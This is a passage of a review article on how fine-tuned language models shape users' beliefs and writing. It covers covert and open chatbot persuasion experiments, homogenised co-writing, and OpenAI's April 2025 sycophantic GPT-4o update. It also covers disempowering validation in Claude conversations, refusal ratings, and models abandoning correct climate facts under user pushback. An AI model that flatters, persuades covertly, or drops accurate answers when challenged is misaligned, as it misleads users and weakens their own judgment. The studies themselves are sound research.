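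Much of the AI's advantage came from speed and length. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only about five and were just as persuasive as the AI with 12.

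Confident language didn't explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer strengtheners and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for both left its advantage intact. This doesn't contradict the studies of expressed certainty, which tested whether readers would believe a single factual answer. In a long argument about a policy, the amount of apparent evidence may matter more than how sure each sentence sounds.

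Participants could hardly detect inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the participant's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were. If ordinary users are no better at detecting inaccuracy, training on their approval would do little to make a model more accurate in similar conversations.

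Most of the change in opinion had faded five to ten months later. Among the people who took part in a follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

### Persuasion in everyday use

In nearly all such experiments, researchers pay people to consider an argument on a topic they didn't choose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot platform running on DeepSeek and Claude models, and 3,160 registered US voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, the researchers used a system prompt to instruct one group's chatbot to argue discreetly against the user's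 view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other groups used the ordinary version, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point after the covert argument and about 21 after the open conversation. The 0.034 effect on the full scale is only just distinguishable from zero, and the 1-point shift is not.

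The main obstacle was opportunity. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, the chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. To estimate the effect on people who did hear the argument, one can divide the average effect by the increase in the share of people who heard it:

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

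This is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so lack of exposure does not fully explain the difference. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words compared with 212.

Timing exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. If about 40% of the open conversation's effect lasted a month, as in the 2025 experiments, the remaining effect would be about 0.14 standard deviations, or four times the covert effect instead of ten.

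Users given the chatbot with the covert prompt rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were a little less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues also used a public reward model to score replies to the same messages, and the covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than openly persuasive ones. Preference optimisation with a reward like this would therefore discourage open persuasion more than covert persuasion.

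Velez and colleagues used a system prompt, and they acknowledge that training a model to persuade might have a larger effect. Their result also concerns only basic income, a topic that rarely comes up. A trained habit such as leaving out hedges or padding explanations can affect answers on any subject, so users would encounter it far more often. The effect of each answer might be tiny, and no experiment has yet followed users for weeks to see whether the effects add up.

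## Writing with a model's help

A tuned model's tendencies can also reach people who never use one, because its users put its words into their own essays, emails and reviews. Readers of these texts usually can't tell which sentences came from the model, or what the writer would have written alone.

### Co-writing with a base model and a tuned one

Only one experiment seems to have compared a base model with a tuned one as a writing aid, and it is now old. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers to produce short opinion essays on questions such as what students most need to learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the original GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, each on a different topic. When using a model, the writer could press the tab key to see five suggested continuations, then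 accept, edit or ignore them. The experiment produced 300 essays, ten per condition on each of ten topics.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise each essay as a list of key points. They compared the lists using Rouge-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. An essay's homogenisation score is its average similarity to the others on its topic:

$$\text{hom}(d \mid t) = \frac{1}{|D_t| - 1}\sum_{d' \in D_t,\; d' \neq d} \text{sim}(d, d')$$

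Here $d$ is the essay, $t$ is its topic and $D_t$ is the set of essays on that topic. Each topic has ten essays, so each score is the average of nine comparisons. The table also shows two measures of repetition across all the essays in a condition.

| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of key points | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Distinct key points, as a share of all key points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
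| Distinct five-word sequences, as a share of all such sequences | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Share of the text written by the model | – | 36% | 32% |

Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than essays written with GPT-3 or without a model, while GPT-3 made no significant difference. Writers accepted about 70% of suggestions from both models, and GPT-3 contributed slightly more of the text, so the amount of help doesn't explain the result. The sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, and the similarity came from InstructGPT's suggestions, which were less varied than GPT-3's.

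The effect was small, an 8% rise in similarity, and a larger study might show that GPT-3's rise of nearly 3% was also real. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because OpenAI's documentation described this version of InstructGPT (text-davinci-003) as built on a newer base model than the original GPT-3. Both models are long obsolete, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with newer ones.

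Later experiments compare a tuned assistant with no assistant. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, had 200 people write short stories and 400 write advertisements for a digital camera. Half of each group could chat freely with GPT-5-mini, and most of these people asked it for at least one complete draft. The model's drafts were very similar, and many stories opened with "I woke up". People's edits restored much of the variety, but on most measures the final texts were still more alike than those written without AI.

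Jo and Raghavan also offered half the participants a bonus for originality and the other half a bonus for quality. Among people with AI, the originality bonus made the advertisements significantly more varied, though still less varied than the ones people wrote without AI. The stories also became more varied, but not significantly. People rewarded for originality kept consulting the model but copied less of its text. Participants with more experience of AI relied on it more and produced more similar work, so experience alone may not make people's writing more varied.

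The same trade-off appears in *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis in which working with AI slightly improved people's creative output but reduced the diversity of their ideas. Varying the assistant may help preserve that diversity. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), writers who received plots from a set of 300 generated with ten different AI personas produced stories about as varied as those of people working alone. Some of the sameness in other studies may come from giving everyone the same default assistant.

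### Essays that take no side

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) examined whether similar essays still express what their writers think. They asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o-mini, to use however they liked.

The researchers then classed 28 of the 55 as light users, who said the model had written less than 40% of their essay and whose chat records supported this. Twelve of these hadn't let it write any of the essay. The other 27 were heavy users. Compared with people who wrote alone, heavy users felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them. A developer who trained a model on satisfaction ratings would therefore get little warning that users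 felt their writing sounded less like them.

GPT-4o classified each essay as arguing yes, arguing no or neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without the model. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the unassisted essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. The heavy users' essays also contained half as many pronouns and relied more on statistics and expert opinion. Light users' essays resembled those of people who wrote without the model.

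The main weakness is that participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Someone with no firm view on money and happiness may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem because access was random. If light users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group, the relative increase in neutral essays across all 55 would be about 34%, which a study of 100 people could easily fail to detect.

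### Edits that change the argument

Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether people avoid this risk if they write their own draft and ask a model only to edit it. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with five different instructions, then compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

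One student concluded that phasing in self-driving cars would cause lingering tension and that America was perhaps not ready for them, since the advantages didn't outweigh the persistent drawbacks. Asked to revise the essay for grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the tension would last only until production costs fell, that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The edit removed "perhaps" and reversed the student's comparison, so the essay now gives a reason to adopt the cars as grounds for not being ready.

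Across all the essays, students' revisions changed the meaning slightly and in many directions, as measured by embeddings. All three models changed the meaning more, and in the same direction. When told only to revise, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%, while students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models also used both positive and negative words more often.

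The changes models made when told to revise for grammar were partly a response to the expert's comments, which they received with the instruction. Those comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, which gave the models some reason to change the argument. Without the comments, GPT-5-mini's average shift under the grammar instruction fell from 0.042 to 0.013 on one embedding measure, and Gemini's fell from 0.033 to 0.012, so roughly two-thirds of the shift depended on the comments. The paper's "minimal" edits are also poorly named, because that prompt told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length. The larger changes under general instructions are better evidence, though a user who asks for a general revision also invites more change.

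*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), by contrast, found that when language models polished or rephrased people's texts, the texts became more alike in style but kept their semantic content. The two studies used different texts and prompts, which may explain the disagreement. They may also disagree because an overall measure of meaning misses small but important changes. The student's conclusion and Claude Haiku's version share a topic and most of their vocabulary, so they could score as very similar on an automatic measure even though the argument's central comparison has reversed.

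### Peer reviews

Conference reviewers should have more reason to take care than paid participants. Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference that banned AI-generated reviews. A detection tool nevertheless classified 21% of the 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. The researchers compared 18,000 reviews of 9,000 papers, using one review of each paper classified as entirely human-written and one classified as entirely AI-generated.

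The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. The difference is 0.3 points, or about 7%, although the paper's abstract describes it as "a full point higher". AI-generated reviews were also 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility and 84% more likely to comment on scalability, while human reviews were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity.

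Each paper had both kinds of review, so differences in paper quality can't explain the gap in scores. Differences between the reviewers might, because someone who breaks the rules to save time may also be more lenient or care less about a paper's clarity. The detection tool can also make mistakes, although Abdulhai and colleagues describe its false positive rate as low.

None of these three studies included a base model, so they can't show whether fine-tuning caused the changes. But the increase in neutral essays fits earlier evidence that tuned models present both sides more often than base models. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback rewards text that most people find convincing, whether or not it matches what the individual user meant. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

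### The writer's own opinions

A writer who accepts a model's sentences might come to agree with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people replied to a Reddit-style post asking whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from a version of GPT-3 with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

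People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its side. Convenience was part of the reason, since the slant had nearly twice as much effect on posts finished in under 160 seconds as on posts that took four to six minutes. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% entirely from the model, so most didn't just accept whatever it suggested.

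In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had written with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Each assistant shifted opinion in the direction of its slant, one by 0.22 standard deviations and the other by 0.19. Only 10% of people who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, found its suggestions unbalanced.

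The experiment shows the effect of a strongly slanted tool, and ordinary tools probably influence writers less. At first, when a writer argued firmly against the opinion GPT-3 was meant to promote, the model tended to continue the writer's argument. To prevent this, the researchers inserted another hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. They had also tried fine-tuning the model to express an opinion, but it didn't do so consistently. An autocomplete tool with only a mild slant would probably continue its user's argument most of the time.

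Some of the same researchers later ran two more experiments, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that participants in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some received autocomplete suggestions that favoured it, and others read a list of the model's arguments before writing. Autocomplete moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing alone, and more than the list did. So autocomplete doesn't change opinions only by teaching people new arguments.

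Opinions also shifted among the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggestions. Opponents of testing were presumably more likely to refuse suggestions that favoured it, which should have made the effect look smaller in this group. The shift suggests that reading the suggestions while writing can be enough to change someone's view.

The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers warned some participants before they wrote that the suggestions would be biased, and told others just after. Neither measure reduced the shift in opinion, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Across the experiments, about three-quarters of people who received suggestions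 called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

The failed warnings count against the idea that users who expect a slant will correct for it. That idea may hold better for a chatbot's stated opinion, which a user can recognise and discount. With autocomplete, the user is also writing an argument, and may not know what she would have written without the suggestions. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes people who write with AI as moving from asking "What do I think about this?" to asking "Do I agree with this suggestion?" A user could reject every suggestion and still spend the session thinking about the model's points instead of her own.

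Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments couldn't show why people's opinions shifted. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find one side's arguments easier to recall. The experiments also measured only short-term effects. In every experiment, the slant came from the researchers' instructions, not from fine-tuning.

### The person who receives the message

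Recipients form an opinion of a message's sender as well as its subject. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues studied this in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), using Google's "smart replies", short suggested responses that appear below a message. In the first of two experiments, 219 pairs of strangers discussed a policy issue by text. The researchers randomly assigned who could use smart replies, and nobody knew whether their partner had them.

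Smart replies made up 14.3% of messages, and having them available increased the number of messages per minute by about 10%. People who choose to use smart replies may differ from those who don't, so the researchers used the random assignment to estimate the effect of using them. People rated their partner as more cooperative and felt closer to them when the partner used more smart replies. Their own messages also became more positive, even after the researchers excluded any smart replies.

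By contrast, the more people thought their partner was using smart replies, the less cooperative and more domineering they rated that partner, regardless of actual use. People were poor at guessing, with a correlation of only 0.22 between suspected and actual use. Suspicion may not have caused these ratings, because people might suspect smart replies when a partner already seems cold. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and relationships, offers some support for a causal effect. It reports that people see less effort and sincerity in messages they believe involved AI, especially emotional ones, and trust the sender less.

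The evidence that smart replies make conversations more positive is mixed. In the second experiment, each of 291 pairs received either Google's suggestions, only positive suggestions, only negative suggestions or none. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than positive or Google suggestions did, but Google's suggestions didn't make conversations more positive than no suggestions did. These differences almost disappeared when the researchers excluded the suggested messages from the analysis, so people's own wording hardly changed in this experiment.

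Smart replies are much simpler than a tuned chatbot, but the same problem could arise with any tool that makes kind words easy to send. Suppose a colleague who is happy to help sends a warm reply 80% of the time, and an annoyed one does so 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a warm reply multiplies the odds that the colleague is happy to help by 4. If a writing tool raises these rates to 90% and 60%, a warm reply multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A recipient who doesn't know about the tool will read too much into the warmth. This may have happened in the study by Hohenstein and colleagues, where participants liked their partners more when those partners used smart replies, but could rarely tell who was using them.

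### "Delve" and other overused words

Writing tools can also spread particular words. Soon after ChatGPT's release, readers noticed that words such as "delve" and "intricate" had suddenly become more common, especially in scientific papers. Juzek and Ward tested whether human feedback was the cause in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025).

The study first compared the base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model. Each version received the first half of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and continued them, producing more than two million words. The tuned model used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, compared with 4 times for the base model. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the original abstracts did. Some of the most extreme increases are unreliable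 because the words appeared only once or twice in the base model's text. "Nuanced" rose by more than 8,000%, but "radar" also rose by about 2,600%, because a few of the abstracts were about radar.

Next they tested whether people prefer text that contains these words. They gave each word a score based on how much its frequency had risen:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{10} \cdot \frac{f_{\text{tuned}}(w) - f_{\text{base}}(w)}{f_{\text{base}}(w)}$$

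Here $f(w)$ is how often a model uses the word $w$ per million words. "Underscore" scores about 2.8 and "nuanced" about 8.3, and a text's score is the sum of its words' scores. The tuned model then wrote many versions of the same abstracts. Juzek and Ward removed versions that contained notorious words such as "realm", and made 30 pairs with similar lengths but very different scores. They recruited 400 raters. Most were from African countries, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they excluded raters who failed attention checks or answered too fast, 4,039 ratings remained.

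Raters chose the version with the higher score 52.4% of the time, which chance could explain. Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant (p < 0.01), but their test treats all ratings as independent even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but they tested whether the preference differed from 0% instead of from 50%. Based on that model's figures, 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%.

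Preference optimisation could amplify even a preference this small. In the idealised limit with β = 0.1, it would turn an even split between the two versions into about 72% to 28%. That shift is still far smaller than the 29-fold increase in "underscore".

The result for "nuanced" also fits poorly with the theory. The word had the largest increase of any, yet raters chose the higher-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when that version contained it, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may now stand out as a sign of AI. Their earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), found hints that raters treat "delve" differently from other overused words, perhaps for the same reason. Raters who worked before ChatGPT became famous may have had different tastes.

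Supervised fine-tuning is another possible cause. Juzek and Ward consider human feedback the most plausible explanation because no one has shown that instruction tuning leads to overused words. But the two Llama versions differ in every stage of fine-tuning, and a model could pick up "underscore" by imitating another model's example answers, even if no rater preferred it. Juzek and Ward suggest OLMo for further tests, and its checkpoints would help separate the stages.

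### Published text and speech

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether published writing has become more uniform. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* reports that texts on several online platforms became less varied in complexity after ChatGPT's release, with a sharp initial drop and a further decline as use of language models grew. The timing alone is weak evidence that language models caused the decline, but the same project's rewriting experiment also supports that explanation.

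*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examines 44 years of papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction and mostly finds no decline in linguistic diversity. Vocabulary became more varied, with one standard measure up 18.9%, and variation in sentence length hardly changed. The study presents this as contradicting the claim that language models reduce such diversity.

The contradiction is weaker than it appears, because the vocabulary within each paper can become more varied while papers become more alike. If a hundred authors all add "underscore", "multifaceted" and "nuanced" to their usual vocabulary, each paper uses a wider range of words, but the papers have more words in common. The CHI study's most direct measure of overlap is the number of four-word phrases that papers share. Papers from 2021 to 2025 shared about a tenth more of these phrases than papers from the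 previous decade, and the increase remained after the researchers removed vocabulary related to AI.

There is less evidence about speech. According to Abdulhai and colleagues, a 2024 study by Yakura and colleagues shows that people have begun to adopt language models' patterns when they talk. But speech might have changed in this way without the models, because almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, as Juzek and Ward point out. Speakers may also be reading from scripts that a model helped to write. To link such changes to fine-tuning, researchers could take the words that a tuned model uses far more than its base model and check whether their use in unscripted speech is rising faster than its earlier trend.

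## Deployed systems: incidents, conversation logs and audits

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the chatbot's instructions and recruited its users. Company records, conversation logs and outside tests cover the products people actually use, but they usually lack a control.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first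 statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Every such update involves new fine-tuning. OpenAI tests many small changes separately, then combines them into one model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer for qualities such as correctness and safety and for whether users like it, and OpenAI sets each signal's weight. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

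A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose the total reward is

$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}} + w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

where $w$ is the weight on users' ratings. An honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The last column assumes that the model starts out giving both answers equally often and reaches the idealised limit with β = 0.1. All the numbers are made up, since OpenAI has not published its weights.

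| Weight on users' ratings | Reward for the honest answer | Reward for the flattering answer | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 14% |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 60% |

The primary signal favors honesty by the same amount in every row. Flattery becomes the more common answer only because the other signal has more weight.

The results of OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. None of the tests it required for a launch measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, where a small number of users try the new version, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it.

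The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault because their measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the update had added to training. A model that learns to win approval by agreeing with people will get higher ratings.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour or personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B test results are good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let some users try new versions early and comment on them.

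This incident is unusually direct evidence that fine-tuning can make a commercial chatbot more sycophantic. OpenAI knew what it had changed, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues had to assume what had changed between two releases of GPT-4o. The two versions in this incident also ran in the same product within days of each other, and restoring the old one brought back more balanced answers.

The incident is much weaker evidence about which change was responsible. The update also altered how the model used memory and added fresher data, and the rollback reversed everything at once. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Training a version without the thumbs signal would test this, but the company's account describes no such experiment. It also gives no figures for how sycophantic either version was, so outsiders can't check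 the explanation, and it includes no data on what users came to believe during those few days.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) also used thumbs ratings in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, someone who cares about a forest might ask an AI to write her comment on a plan to clear it, then submit text that doesn't express her position.

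A transcript seldom reveals what a person really values, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each relevant conversation none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales.

| Potential for | What would count as severe | Most common form | Usual course of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | Agreeing with what the user already believes | Gets worse |
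| Distorted value judgments | The user hands over moral judgment systematically | Verdicts on the character of people the user knows | Stays about the same |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | Complete scripts for personal messages | Stays about the same |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe categories were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about healthcare and wellness, but less than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues point out that at the 0.076% rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

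They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written. They found signs of harm involving beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and involving actions in 0.018%. They consider these figures lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

Errors by the classifier, however, could make the figures too high. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, false alarms alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. The published check on its severity ratings is also lenient. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale, a classifier that always chose "mild" would pass that test unless the human had chosen "severe". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates. The rankings are more trustworthy than the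 rates, since misclassification is unlikely to explain why relationship advice scores so much higher than programming.

Models most often distorted users' beliefs through sycophantic validation. The second most common way was false precision, in which the model gave exact answers about things nobody could know, such as what another person was thinking. Fabrication was rare. A model could therefore do well on tests of factual accuracy and still mislead people in these conversations, where it typically confirms what the user already believes.

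### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. On all three scales, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average where users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, probably because the signs of this often included regret. Users who have accepted a false belief don't know that anything is wrong, so they have no such reason to rate the conversation down.

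These ratings cover whole conversations, and only some users give them. They also don't measure how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People who ask for a verdict or a script may simply be pleased to get one. Even so, the pattern suggests training directly on such ratings would reward some of the behaviour that raised concern in the study, as OpenAI suspects happened with GPT-4o.

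Anthropic's preference model did better than the raw ratings. For 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 answers each and let the preference model choose the best. Giving it more answers to choose from did little to change how disempowering the chosen ones were. Anthropic had trained this model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may have offset users' taste for validation without reversing it. But the test doesn't show what reinforcement learning would do with the same scores. With Claude 2's preference model, picking the best of several answers reduced one kind of sycophancy, but it increased during reinforcement learning.

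Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any one cause. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around May, and their training may have contributed, but the increase was gradual, and they also found that users showed more signs of vulnerability. The mix of rated conversations may have changed too. If better models make fewer simple mistakes, people send fewer complaints about failed code, and personal conversations become a larger share of the ratings.

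### Refusals and user votes

People's votes on refusals are much less favourable. Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, using a classifier to separate refusals on ethical grounds from those that cited a technical limitation. Ethical refusals won significantly less often than either technical refusals or ordinary answers. Their win rate was 8%, compared with 36% without a refusal, according to Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*. (The second figure is probably below half because visitors can also vote for a tie or for "both are bad", as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains.)

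Someone who asks for help with something dangerous will vote against a model that declines too, so a low win rate doesn't mean the refusals were wrong. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of refusing, because Pasch didn't adjust for differences between the prompts that models refuse and the ones they answer.

Kireyev used a natural experiment to try to isolate the effect of a refusal. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev estimated the effect by comparing how often users sent another message when the model's first reply was a refusal and when it was an answer.

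The logs covered 15 models, some of which appeared in more than one collection of conversations. Refusals had a significant effect in seven of the 13 combinations of model and collection with precise enough data. They made users less likely to continue by between 2.9 percentage points, for one set of GPT-4o conversations, and 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six combinations showed no clear effect. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, refusals may have prolonged conversations, because people kept trying to get the same request through.

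That last case shows why continuing a conversation is an ambiguous measure. A user may write again because she is interested or annoyed, and may leave because she already has what she needs. The method also assumes that near-identical prompts have no differences, such as a phrase meant to get around the model's safety training, that affect both the model and the user.

The only base model in the main results, a 13-billion-parameter Llama, showed no effect (+0.3 points, interval −1.2 to +1.8). Kireyev suggests that users may react mainly to refusals by safety-tuned models. One base model is weak evidence, though, and its users may have been about equally likely to leave no matter what it wrote.

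People can also dislike a refusal more than a false answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with made-up ones and least satisfied with refusals. Explaining an occasional refusal raised satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91. Participants may not have realised the made-up answers were false, but the same is true of many people who rate chatbots. Training a model on such ratings would teach it to guess rather than refuse.

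### Medical disclaimers

Chatbots have also become less likely to say that they aren't doctors. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images and searched the answers for disclaimers. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers to the questions in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025. For the images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

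Developers may have trained models to omit disclaimers because users find them tiresome, or models may have added fewer of them as they became better at medicine. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

The effect on users is also uncertain. A routine disclaimer carries little information, so losing it may do little harm if a specific warning takes its place. "See a doctor today if the pain spreads to your arm" is more useful than "I am not a doctor". But if nothing replaces the disclaimer, users lose a sign that the answer might be wrong.

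### Climate facts under pressure

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, an audit of up to 33 models. The audit used nine datasets, 13 languages and 656 questions about climate policy, according to *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026). The best models got 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions right.

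The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 of the models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and finally by presenting fabricated evidence. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that every model gave in and that some endorsed falsehoods, for example by denying that carbon dioxide is the chief cause of global warming. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

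Every model gave way on some answers, but not on all of them. If accuracy started at about 90%, a fall of 31 to 35 points means that the models abandoned between 34% and 39% of their correct answers. Roughly eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. That is a share of the changed answers, not of all challenges. Together, the two figures suggest that a single "I don't think that's right" was enough to overturn about three correct answers in ten.

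That is still a serious failure, because the user had given no reason to change the answer. It mostly affects people who are already mistaken, since anyone who accepts the first answer gets an accurate one. Someone who doubts the science and objects may come away believing that the chatbot agrees with her.

A test that challenges only correct answers can't show whether a model responds to evidence, because the model never has a good reason to change its answer. Challenging wrong answers as well would help. If a model gives up right and wrong answers equally often, users can't learn from a change whether the first answer was wrong. If it gives up 90% of its wrong answers and 35% of its right ones, objecting is a useful way to check an answer, but it risks replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

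Global Issues describes the tendency to agree as "built-in", but the audit tested finished products and can't show where the tendency came from. Fine-tuning is a likely contributor, given what happened with GPT-4o. Other weaknesses the audit found probably have more to do with pretraining. For example, accuracy was 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili, and Heath notes that models did worse in languages with less text online.

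A chatbot can also adapt to a user's views before the user objects to anything. In December 2025, the campaign group Global Witness tested Grok and ChatGPT with invented users who had different attitudes to science. *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (The Nerve, 2025) reports that both chatbots gave these users inconsistent answers, and that Grok offered climate conspiracy theories to one who seemed to distrust science. The developer's instructions could produce this behaviour as easily as fine-tuning could.

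### Delusional beliefs after long conversations

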